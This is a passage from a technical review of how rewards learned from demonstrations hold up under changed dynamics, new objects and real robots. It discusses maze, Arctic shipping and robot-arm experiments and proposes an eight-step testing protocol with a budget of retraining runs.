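where the last factor is the spectral norm of the difference, a standard measure of the size of a matrix. This is a formal version of the idea that rewards survive small changes, but "small" is very strict. In a maze with 49 cells and five actions, and with γ = 0.9, the first two factors come to about 28. A single new wall changes where one move leads, which already makes the norm at least 1.4. The right-hand side is then about 40, and every sine is below 1 anyway, so the inequality says nothing about even one moved wall.

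The size of the constants is a further obstacle. With the usual randomness bonus at weight 1, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the two-expert bound contains the factor e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and stress that these are worst-case conditions. The results are best read as advice on choosing environments, since they can't be used to certify a particular reward.

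### One hundred mazes, and which to learn from

Villin and colleagues turn this advice into an algorithm. The learner has a fixed set of environments and chooses which one the expert demonstrates in next. This makes sense when changing the environment is easy and the expert's time is limited.

Each maze is a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, can move in four directions or wait, and earns a reward for waiting on any of three goal cells. For each run, a program generates 100 mazes by adding walls at random. In roughly a third of them, the walls block every goal. In the rest, the shortest route to a goal ranges from 4 steps to about 44.

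The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the reward from the demonstrations so far.
2. For each maze, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in each part of the reward.
3. Compare this with the information from earlier demonstrations, and pick the maze that would add the most.
4. Ask for a demonstration in that maze, and start again.

The baseline takes the mazes in turn, so after 100 demonstrations it has used each maze once. Active selection reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations, averaged over 20 runs. It also had an advantage with sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

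The fivefold saving came from a version that selects mazes actively from the first demonstration. This version skips the warm-up that the theoretical guarantees require, in which the learner takes the mazes in turn. When the warm-up took up a third of the budget, active selection needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. Villin and colleagues measured the loss on the same 100 mazes that were available for learning, and the simulated expert followed the assumed model of behaviour exactly.

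A second experiment tests the rewards on new dynamics. Each run has ten source environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and the expert gives 100 demonstrations. The score is the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions. In "uniform" sets of source environments, rewards should transfer about equally well between any two, while in "arbitrary" sets some environments are much more isolated than others. The losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

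| Where the demonstrations come from | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, copied policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In uniform sets, almost all of the benefit comes from using several environments. Taking them in turn cuts the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and selecting them carefully cuts it by only another 0.29. In arbitrary sets, selection matters more. Using several environments cuts the loss by 4.8, and selection cuts it by about another 7.0.

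The last two rows count against the usual design with one source environment. The copied policy did better on unseen dynamics than new policies trained on the learned reward, the reverse of the 2017 maze and ant results. The learned rewards here take both the state and the action as inputs, so they can encode the source dynamics, and the score is the worst of 1,000 cases. The order might have been different with a state-only reward or an average score.

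Villin and colleagues aimed for an average second principal angle of 0.79 radians in the uniform sets, but their search reached only 0.03, compared with 0.57 in the arbitrary sets. In theory, larger angles should help, but rewards learned from several environments had losses at least four times as high in the arbitrary sets as in the uniform ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit. The arbitrary sets may also contain environments where the expert has few useful choices. Still, the angle alone is not enough to judge a collection of environments.

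### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

The algorithm often asked for demonstrations in mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. These demonstrations are still useful, because an expert who wanders evenly through an open maze shows that none of the reachable cells is worth more than the others. That rules out every learned reward that wrongly favors one of those cells.

The robot has an equivalent building, where each door leads to either room with equal probability. The choice of door there doesn't change the chance of reaching each room, so the demonstrator's odds depend only on x. If the demonstrator uses both doors equally often, x must be 0. Combined with x + 9y = 9 from the original building, this gives y = 1.

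Experts who are nearly indifferent between actions are also informative for a statistical reason. If an expert takes an action with probability p, a small change in the action's relative value changes that probability in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an expert who picks each door equally often, but only about 0.0001 for the demonstrator in the original building, where the doors differ in value by 9. An observer would need a very large number of demonstrations from that building to tell a difference of 9 from one of 8.

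The same building is useless for testing a finished reward. It is the row with a chance of 0.5 in the table of unreliable doors, where both doors return 4.5 and the frozen reward has a transfer gap of 0. In an unsolvable maze, too, every policy earns the same true return, 0. Villin and colleagues could still detect a wrong reward there, because their loss includes the expert's bonus for randomness, and a policy loses some of that bonus by heading for a place that the wrong reward makes attractive. The standard transfer test counts only the true reward, so it would miss the error.

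Villin and colleagues select environments for learning. Using their method to select tests would extend it, and the selection rule would probably have to change. A learning environment should make the expert's behaviour sensitive to the reward, but in a test environment the policy for a wrong reward should also differ from the policy for the right one in a way that lowers the true return. For the robot, that favours the complete swap over the random doors.

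Villin and colleagues also tried selecting all the mazes in advance, without looking at any demonstrations, and this did worse than selecting them one at a time. In the small random problems, selecting in advance worked almost as well. Experimenters would normally want to fix a test before seeing any results, so that they can't pick changes that favor their method. If the maze result carries over to tests, fixing the changes in advance may make it harder to find the most revealing ones.

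Testing on a random set also makes it possible to estimate how often a learned reward fails. If a reward succeeded in 100 out of 100 randomly drawn mazes, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate in mazes from that generator is below 3%. If a third of the mazes were unsolvable, only about 67 would count as tests, and the limit would rise to about 4.4%. Hand-picked or deliberately difficult changes can't support such a figure, though difficult ones are better for finding out how bad the failures can be. The figure also applies only to what the generator varies, so a reward that succeeds in every arrangement of walls could still fail on a slippery floor.

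## Arctic ship routes and robots among new objects: shifts closer to use

Working ships and household robots face changes that no generator produced. Researchers have begun to test learned rewards on real shipping records, unfamiliar objects and physical robots. These tests are closer to use, but most of them lack something the simulated tests had, such as a known true reward, a change in dynamics or a newly trained policy.

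### Held-out voyages on an unchanged sea

*Does Latent Context Help?* uses data on 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, made between July and October each year from 2016 to 2024. It divides the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. The reward function's inputs include ice thickness, wind, the ship's registered characteristics, and the distance and bearing to its destination.

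The researchers mainly wanted to know whether ships have hidden preferences that a shared reward misses. PEMIRL, an extension of AIRL, infers a code for each ship from a few of its voyages and uses it as an input to the reward. To test the rewards, the researchers froze them and trained PPO agents on them from scratch, in 200 rounds of 64 simulated voyages. The score is the share of held-out voyages that reached their destination within 512 steps, averaged over the last 40 rounds. None of the 41 test ships appeared in the training data, though a test voyage can still follow a route that other ships took in training.

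The dynamics are the same in training and test voyages, which use the same map, and a given move from a given cell always leads to the same next cell. Ice and wind vary from month to month, but only as inputs to the reward. They can't slow or block a simulated ship, although heavy ice slows real ones. So this is a retraining test with new ships and voyages, and it can't detect a reward that has absorbed the dynamics.

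| Training signal | Typical probability of a ship's actual move | Voyages that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.15 | 8.9% |
| Linear reward | 0.17 | 17.5% |
| AIRL, main version | 0.23 | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| PEMIRL | 0.20 | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| GAIL discriminator | 0.25 | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| AIRL, canonical version | 0.24 | 80.9% ± 6.1 |

(The probabilities are geometric means, converted from log-likelihoods. They measure how well each model predicted held-out voyages. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.)

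GAIL was the control because its discriminator isn't meant to serve as a reward. Its score means agents can pass this test without a reward that separates the goal from the dynamics.

The main AIRL version is also similar to GAIL. It trains a classifier and uses the raw output f(s,a) as the reward, without AIRL's usual split into a reward and a shaping term. GAIL's signal, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + exp f), which increases with f, so similar scores from the two methods are unsurprising.

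GAIL's policy matched the ships' behavior poorly, so the discriminator could still provide a useful training signal, which it loses once the policy matches the expert. The policy gave the ships' actual moves a typical probability of 0.25, while an LSTM, a network that also uses the voyage so far as input, gave them 0.44. With three seeds, the 95% interval for GAIL's average runs from about 35% to 88%, so its true average could be much better or much worse than AIRL's.

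The canonical version keeps the split and freezes just the state-only part, g, as Fu and colleagues recommended. It leads the main version by 22 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 36, so the lead is probably real. It can't come from handling new dynamics, since there were none. The researchers credit the form of the reward and the stability of training. Results also depend heavily on implementation. Agents trained on rewards from the original PEMIRL code arrived in 35% of voyages, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and for one seed they did no better than random moves.

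The linear reward failed in a different way. Its agents' arrival rate rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%, because PPO trained them to loiter in high-reward waters, which yielded more reward than arriving. If training had stopped at the peak, the final arrival rate would have been more than twice as high.

Loitering is a typical result of a badly set constant in the reward when episodes can end early. In an appendix, the researchers argue that inputs that stay constant over a voyage, such as the ship's characteristics, can't affect the linear reward's policy. That would be true if every voyage had the same length, but here a voyage ends when the ship arrives. Removing these inputs lowered the linear model's typical probability from 0.17 to 0.15, the level of chance, which is hard to reconcile with their argument.

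### Scoring a reward that nobody wrote down

Nobody knows an Arctic captain's true reward. It surely includes arriving, but also ice, fuel and time. A hand-written reward of −1 per step until arrival would have been a useful extra control. It has no term for ice, yet agents trained on it might arrive more often than any in the table.

Comparing whole routes gives a different ranking. The researchers used a planner to compute routes from the rewards and measured the largest gap between each computed route and the real one. This gap averaged 45.6 km for the linear reward. The AIRL and PEMIRL routes were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. With the same planner as the linear reward, their gaps were 947 km and 1,030 km. The linear reward's routes followed the right corridor, but none of the six shown ended at the destination.

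Surprisingly, PPO agents trained on these rewards arrive in 59% of voyages, even though the routes planned from the same rewards wander badly. PPO may be optimising the rewards imperfectly. If the planner's routes are the ones that score best under these rewards, a better learner might arrive less often. This is only a suspicion, because the planner and PPO treat later rewards differently.

Ranking by prediction gives a third order, with the LSTM first even though it has no reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for robots. A reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and an accurate measure of progress can still be unsuitable for control.

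Without a true reward, a single score is not enough. Arrival tests one necessary part of the goal, route similarity tests the rest but penalises good routes that no ship took, and prediction doesn't test optimisation. Researchers can also use people as the reference by training one policy on the learned reward and another on human judgements of the same task, then comparing the two. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues did this with a real robot, as described below.

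### A laptop, a paintbrush and a lump of clay

A household robot also encounters objects that were not in its demonstrations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near electronics". Both rules fit the demonstrations, but only the second would keep a glass of water away from a phone. The theorems about transfer don't apply here, because they assume that the dynamics change while the set of states stays fixed, and a new object adds states.

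GIFT keeps the learned reward frozen and changes the trajectories it scores. A language model first compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories and writes down the person's likely intent. When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object with the same role under that intent, or marks it as irrelevant. If the robot learned to pack a paintbrush and the intent is "pack art supplies", modelling clay counts as a paintbrush but a toothbrush does not. The frozen reward then scores the trajectory with the matched training objects in place of the new ones.

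Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. In each scene, they used the reward to pick the preferred trajectory from each of 250 pairs. GIFT beat the next-best way of matching objects by 20% on the two harder tasks and by 7% on the two easier ones. On a real robot arm, it ranked small sets of ready-made trajectories.

No policy was trained on these rewards, and ranking is an easier test than training. Suppose each irrelevant object independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly rewarded. The chance of at least one mistake is then 19% among four such objects and 92% among 50, and a learner that is free to pick up anything will tend to find it. GIFT also receives the names of the objects as text, whereas a robot in a kitchen would first have to recognise them.

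Testing new objects separately from other changes goes back at least to *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), by Toyer, Shah and colleagues. They objected that the goal in tests like the disabled ant is trivial, usually to run forwards. In MAGICAL, a robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace in eight tasks, such as sorting the blocks by colour. All the demonstrations for a task come from one arrangement. Separate tests then change the layout, colours, shapes, number of blocks, or friction and motor strength. A hand-written function scores each attempt from 0 to 1. All attempts at a task last equally long, so the time at which an attempt ends provides no information about the goal.

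| Method | Demonstrated arrangement | Small shifts in position | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The two methods average 0.35 and 0.36 over the last three columns, but these averages hide a difference in how they generalise. Cloning scored higher with new colours, and GAIL scored higher with new layouts and shapes. Each method ran with five seeds per task. These are all policy-transfer results because neither method retrained on a frozen reward, although the benchmark would allow it.

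Later research on robot rewards moved from coloured blocks to camera images and written instructions. The newer benchmarks cover far more objects and robots, and some still isolate a single change.

### Reward models that judge videos

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input. When used as a reward model, it takes a video of a robot and the robot's instruction, and estimates how much of the task the robot completed. This is attractive because one frozen model could supply rewards for tasks and robots that were not in its training data.

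*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot. People had checked the correct mark for each episode, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team's own model, RoboReward 8B, did best, with an average error of 0.67 marks, but its error on one two-armed robot was 1.39. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across the robots and scenes that the team singled out.

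Lee and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve a robot arm's existing policy on two tasks, then ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of the reward | Moved the toy monkey | Opened the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The human row stands in for the true reward, so the transfer gaps for RoboReward 8B are 25 and 10 points. With 20 trials each, the 95% interval for the larger gap is about 25 ± 29 points, so the true gap could be zero. The trials also don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The policy started with some skill, so this is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

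In three simulated tasks, more accurate rewards led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recordings is a useful guide to performance in training. *Grana* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two held-out tasks, where policies trained on its rewards succeeded in 65.0% and 66.7% of attempts, against 50.0% and 41.7% for the strongest rival. Those policies learned from 50 recorded attempts on one task and 45 on the other and couldn't collect new experience, so they had little chance to encounter errors in the reward.

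Other benchmarks test reward models only on recordings. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept 2,390 videos fixed and reworded the instructions in 21,673 ways without changing their meaning. In one example, a model scored the same video 1 or 5 depending on whether the instruction was to pick up a radish and then place it in a bowl, or to place it in the bowl after picking it up. When the rewording replaced an action with the state it should produce, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory judgments of success on 30% of the videos and RoboReward 8B on 11%.

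Jeung and colleagues then had each model choose the best of 20 recorded attempts. Among 11 models, those that gave contradictory answers more often made worse choices, with a correlation of 0.88. This is good evidence that wording matters when choosing among recordings. A learner usually trains on a single wording, though, so it would encounter a consistent error rather than a contradiction. How much that error would harm learning remains untested.

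### When success and a new mistake rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies on two frozen reward models, RoboReward 8B and one from *Robometer* (2026), and checked what the robot actually did. In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of three, and a typical mistake is to open the upper one. The simulator records which drawer moved, so the experimenters don't have to rely on the reward model's score.

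Before training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward during training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate rose steadily, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The usual accuracy check misses it too. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

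Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the initial policy p₀, the ideal result gives each outcome x the probability

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it competes with, even if it isn't the best. The wrong drawer only has to beat a robot that achieves nothing.

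The next table applies the formula to rounded starting rates and invented scores. An attempt that opens no drawer scores 0.2. In the first case, opening the right drawer scores 0.8 and opening the wrong one scores 0.7. The second case swaps these two scores.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Case 1: right | Case 1: wrong | Case 2: right | Case 2: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
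| 0.5 | 35% | 23% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 29% | 37% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 14% | 86% |

In the first case, the mistake grows and then shrinks as the penalty weakens and training optimises the reward harder. In the second, success more than doubles before it collapses. At moderate strength, both look like progress, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The formula uses only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. For a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, with no such rise in the other two. They also fixed the problem in both tasks by redrawing the video with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, then scoring the redrawn video.

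The mistake carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials per reward, the policies trained on Robometer opened only the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the completion signal. The initial policy did so in 8.3% of trials.

### A small car outside its simulator

The drawer policies behaved on the real arm much as they had in simulation, but such similarity isn't guaranteed. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used imitation methods to train policies in simulation, then ran them on a one-tenth-scale race car without retraining. Their own method, DBF, forces the learned reward to be positive in states it treats as safe and negative in unsafe ones.

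| Method | Collisions, simulated test | Collisions, real car | Goal reached, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DBF with GAIL | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DBF with MPAIL | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

For the two versions of GAIL, this is policy transfer. MPAIL instead simulates many short drives at each moment and uses the learned reward to choose between them, so it optimises a frozen reward in the new environment. With DBF rewards, planning did far better than the transferred policy. That fits the old argument for learning rewards, but the planner also had a model of the car and an estimate of later rewards. Planning alone was not enough, since plain MPAIL also planned and never reached the goal.

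DBF with GAIL shows that good results in simulation may not carry over to a real car. In simulation, it drove without collisions and had a slightly better average task score than AIRL. The real car still avoided every obstacle but almost never reached its destination. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the car and to the lack of planning. The obstacle layouts also differed between the two tests, which may explain some of the drop.

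Even this test was easier than ordinary use, because a motion-capture system in the room supplied the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. The experiment therefore leaves out errors from cameras and other onboard sensors.

### Which shifts the experiments cover

| Shift in use | Closest tests | What the tests scored |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | *GIFT*; *CriticHack* | rankings of given trajectories; further-trained policies |
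| New layouts | MAGICAL; the moved-wall maze | copied policies; new policies |
| New sensors | the mix of camera views in *RoboReward* | marks for recordings |
| New users | unseen ships in the Arctic study; rewritten instructions in ROBORMBENCH | new policies; marks for recordings |
| New tasks | *RoboReward*; *Grana* | further-trained policies; policies trained on recordings |
| Wear | the disabled ant; the ant with changed joint damping | new policies |
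| A learner that optimises harder | *CriticHack*; the linear Arctic reward | further-trained policies; new policies |

Sensors and wear have the least coverage. *RoboReward* compares recordings from different robots and cameras, but the tasks also differ, so the errors can't be attributed to the camera. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) adapts a reward model's instructions to a few demonstration videos and warns that the result may fail if visual conditions change before policy training. A leg that suddenly stops working is a poor model of wear, because a worn joint weakens over months.

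Unlike the others, the shift in the last row can happen without any change in the environment. A better learning algorithm or a longer run is enough to take the policy to states where nobody has checked the reward. An owner who upgrades the algorithm but keeps the old reward therefore introduces a shift, perhaps without noticing.

These experiments are also a good reason to use simple simulated tests. In the Arctic, nobody can train PPO on the true reward, so nobody can tell whether the reward or PPO kept some voyages from arriving. On the small car, the physics and the obstacle layout changed together, so their effects can't be separated. In a maze, the experimenter knows the true reward, can change one wall at a time and can run hundreds of trials. The best evidence in *CriticHack* comes from simulation for the same reasons. The simulator labels every outcome and provides a correct reward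 for comparison, and the experimenters could repeat the training eight times for each of the two main rewards. They needed the physical arm only to confirm the result.

A compromise is to use a known reward in a realistic environment, as the Arctic study did on a small scale. To test whether PEMIRL would pick up two sailing styles, the researchers added a preference for northern or southern waters, of known strength, to the learned linear reward and generated about 960 voyages by 40 artificial ships on the real map. PEMIRL still predicted moves less well than plain AIRL. Similar data could be used for a retraining test with a known true reward, and a map on which heavy ice slowed the ships would add the missing change in dynamics.

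## What the experiments have in common and a stronger test protocol

The table compares the main experiments that trained new policies on frozen rewards. "Copied policy" means policy transfer, and "10 × 5" means ten learned rewards with five new policies trained on each.

| Experiment | Change in dynamics | Who chose it | Targets | Rewards and seeds | Learner | Controls | Source retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
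| Maze and ant, 2017 | a moved wall; an injury | the method's designers | 1 per task | 5 runs, split unclear | TRPO | true reward, copied policy | no |
| Maze repeated, 2020 | the same moved wall | taken from 2017 | 1 | 1 × 9 per method | PPO | true reward, reward distances | yes |
| DARL on the ant, 2022 | gravity; in a later test, joint damping too | random draw from the designers' range | 20 | at least 3 runs | PPO | true reward, copied policy | yes |
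| McKinney and colleagues | none | – | 0 | 10 × 5 | SAC | policy trained alongside | yes |
| PPO and SAC pairings, 2024 | walls, an injury, longer legs | partly taken from 2017 | 4 | 5 runs, split unclear | PPO and SAC | true reward (SAC only), copied policy | no |
| *MAVRL* | slips, gravity and wind, link lengths | the method's designers | graded series in 4 environments | 10 runs | PPO in LunarLander | copied policy | yes |
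| Villin and colleagues | random transitions | a random generator | 1,000 | 20 rewards | exact planning | true reward, copied policies, GAIL | yes |
| *Does Latent Context Help?* | none (new ships and voyages) | – | 0 | 3 runs | PPO | GAIL, random moves | yes |

Every experiment in the table has a gap. The experiment that separates rewards and seeds most clearly doesn't change the dynamics, and the one with 1,000 targets uses environments of only 20 states. The only experiment with two learners has no source retraining. Combining the experiments doesn't fill these gaps, because their methods, tasks and true rewards differ.

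The most common fault is that the people who designed or promoted a method also chose the few targets it was tested on. Several papers also report how many runs were done without making clear whether each run had its own learned reward.

Some of the disagreements are probably real. The copied policy did much worse than the learned reward in the 2017 maze, but it did better on DARL's ant when both gravity and joint damping changed, and in the random environments of Villin and colleagues. The 2017 reward depended only on the state, while the other two rewards also depended on the action. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested both kinds of reward on all three sets of targets.

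### Eight steps

1. Fix the claim and the family of dynamics before training. Otherwise the experimenters can pick a change that suits their method, even without meaning to.
2. Learn at least ten rewards, from separate demonstrations and seeds, and keep them all. A single reward may be a lucky one, especially if it is the best of several.
3. Retrain in the source first. Otherwise a low score in the target has two possible explanations.
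4. Draw targets at random across several sizes of change, and add a few that separate rival rewards. One hand-picked target can't show how often rewards fail, and random targets can miss the worst errors.
5. Use at least two learners, tune them on the true reward only, and repeat some runs at other reward scales. Otherwise the score may depend more on the learner's settings than on the reward.
6. Run four controls: the true reward with the same learner, policy transfer, a GAIL discriminator and a constant reward. A good score means little if one of the last three can match it.
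7. Report both gaps with intervals, the worst case and a reward distance. An average can hide complete failures, and a good score can hide a wrong reward.
8. Have a third party hold back some targets. Researchers who see every target will gradually adapt their methods to them.

### What to settle before training

A testable claim might be that new policies lose at most 15 points in 100 in mazes with two to four moved walls. The family is then a program that generates such mazes. Ready-made families have existed for as long as the maze and ant tests. *Reproducibility and Reusability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Henderson, 2017) released sets of simulated robots with altered gravity, altered body parts and added obstacles.

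Experimenters also have to decide which version of the reward to freeze. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) uses one from an earlier point in training, because the final version might fit the last policy too closely. This is sensible if experimenters choose the point beforehand, but if they choose it by true score in the target, their method uses information from the hidden reward.

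The implementation also has to be able to handle the source task. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which covers ten runs per task with unchanged dynamics, AIRL reached 98% of the expert's normalised score on the ant but 46% on a two-legged walker. GAIL reached 96% on the walker, so the task is feasible. If AIRL failed a transfer test on the walker, the result would be hard to interpret, but a failure on the ant would be worth investigating.

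### Random targets and chosen targets

Sestini and colleagues used two games with randomly generated levels. They learned a reward on a few fixed levels, then used it to train a new agent on newly generated ones. Because the new levels were random, the experimenters couldn't hand-pick ones that favored the learned reward. They also copied a GAIL policy to the new levels as a control.

They also identified a problem with experiments that use several source environments. Suppose a level has one to ten objects and one to six enemies, which makes 60 combinations, and the expert plays only three of them. If the learning policy plays all 60, the discriminator can recognise the expert from the numbers of objects and enemies, without using behaviour. They solved this by letting the policy play only the expert's levels while the reward was being learned.

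Experimenters should measure the size of the change in each target environment by how much performance the copied policy loses, since a 10% increase in gravity may be trivial for one robot and disabling for another. They should also check that training on the true reward in the target clearly beats acting at random. If it doesn't, no reward can do well there, so the target can't show whether a learned reward transfers.

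An experimenter can look for target environments that distinguish two learned rewards, both of which pass in the source, without knowing the true reward. In each candidate environment, the experimenter trains a policy on each reward, scores it with the other reward, and keeps the environment if both policies score badly. For the delivery robot, the two rewards could be the correct one and the frozen one that always favours the left door. If each door leads to the wrong room 1% of the time, both policies go left, so the environment does not distinguish the two rewards. If the rooms are swapped, the policies choose different doors and each loses 9 under the other's reward.

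This search misses any error that the rivals share. It is also designed to find unusually difficult targets, so their scores belong in a separate column, outside the average.

Some targets require information that the training data doesn't contain. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a clear example called InitShift, in which the agent moves through a small tree with four endpoints. The expert starts at the root and always goes to the best endpoint, which is in one half of the tree. The learner starts in the other half and has to choose between two endpoints that no demonstration visits. Demonstrations can't show which of the two is better, although comparisons could. Failure on such a target reflects a gap in the data that a better algorithm for learning from the same demonstrations wouldn't fix.

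### Tuning on the true reward

For LunarLander, *MAVRL* tuned PPO's retraining settings and the reward model's settings together, judging each combination by true return. The PPO settings included the learning rate, the discount factor and about nine others. Tuning the two together can produce a learner that compensates for the faults of one particular reward.

The protocol instead tunes each learner once, on the true reward, in the source and a few spare environments, then uses the same settings for every reward and target. This is slightly unfair to learned rewards, because settings that suit the true reward may not suit a learned one of a different scale. Repeating some runs with the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 and 10 limits this problem and shows whether the reward works at only one scale, which users need to know.

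Before rescaling, the experimenters can divide each reward by its standard deviation on one fixed set of transitions. They should not shift the mean unless all episodes have the same length. Sestini and colleagues enforced equal lengths by repeating the last step of any episode that ended early, so an agent couldn't escape negative rewards by dying.

### Controls that might pass

Training the same learner on the true reward shows what score is attainable. The other controls test whether something simpler than a correct reward would do as well.

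The copied policy should be trained on the same data as the learned reward. Villin and colleagues included RIME, an imitation method that trains a single policy to cope with several dynamics. In their uniform sets, its worst loss on unseen environments was 4.91, compared with 15.05 for a policy copied from one environment. Rewards learned from several environments in turn had a worst loss of 3.15. Learning a reward therefore seems to cut the loss by about 80% compared with the single-environment policy, but by only about 36% compared with RIME, so most of the apparent benefit comes from having more environments.

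The GAIL discriminator trained new agents about as well as AIRL's main version did in the Arctic study. In the random environments it did much worse than an ordinary learned reward:

| Signal learned in one environment | Worst loss, uniform sets | Worst loss, arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The random environments therefore test more strictly whether a signal separates the goal from the source dynamics. A test that GAIL passes can't support a claim that the reward is disentangled, though it may still be useful.

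A constant reward is the easiest control to run. Freire and colleagues built two tasks in which the agent can either continue or end the episode. Every step earns 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so it is best to continue in the first and stop in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. A third did the reverse. Each could succeed in one task without learning anything about the expert, because a reward with the right sign was enough.

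An agent trained on a constant reward of 1 would also solve the first task perfectly. If that agent does well in a transfer test, for instance because a robot earns points as long as it stays upright, then a good score for a learned reward is weak evidence of transfer. The test should include agents trained on constant rewards of both 1 and −1, since either sign may match the task.

### Reporting the failures as well as the average

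Scores are easiest to compare on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, with the scale set separately for each target and learner. A gap of 12 points below 100 means that training on the learned reward misses 12% of the improvement over random that training on the true reward achieves. Confidence intervals should treat each learned reward as one observation, because errors in a reward affect every policy trained on it.

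The choice of average matters too. Across imitation's five tasks, AIRL's mean score is 0.79, but its interquartile mean is 0.92. The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of the runs, which here probably includes many of the failures on the walker. It summarizes typical performance reasonably well, but someone about to rely on a single learned reward mainly needs to know about that worst quarter. So the report should also give the worst reward, the worst target and the number of rewards that failed.

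Computing an interval with software doesn't guarantee that it is sensible. The same page gives GAIL an interquartile mean of 0.957 and a 95% interval from 0.965 to 0.970, which does not contain that mean. Publishing the individual scores would let readers find the mistake.

The last result to report is a reward distance such as EPIC, along with the coverage distribution used to compute it. If the transfer gap is small but the distance is large, the next step is to look for a target where the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

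### A budget of 720 runs

Suppose the experiment uses 12 environments: the source, eight random targets and three chosen ones. With ten learned rewards, two learners and three seeds, it needs 10 × 2 × 12 × 3 = 720 retraining runs, plus those for the controls.

| Part of the experiment | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards | 10 rewards × 2 learners × 12 environments × 3 seeds | 720 |
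| True reward | 2 learners × 12 environments × 10 seeds | 240 |
| GAIL discriminators | 5 discriminators × 2 learners × 12 environments | 120 |
| Constant rewards | 2 signs × 2 learners × 12 environments × 3 seeds | 144 |
| Two other reward scales | 2 scales × 10 rewards × 2 learners × 3 environments | 120 |
| Total | | 1,344 |

The copied policy needs no training in the targets. Training on the true reward uses ten seeds because every gap is calculated from the resulting score, so an unusually high or low average would shift all the gaps together.

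The next table shows how much cutting each factor reduces precision. It uses invented spreads of 40 points between rewards, 30 between targets and 20 between training runs. The standard errors are for the average gap over the random targets with one learner.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 720 | 16.6 |
| One seed instead of three | 240 | 16.7 |
| Three rewards instead of ten | 216 | 25.5 |
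| Two random targets instead of eight | 360 | 24.8 |

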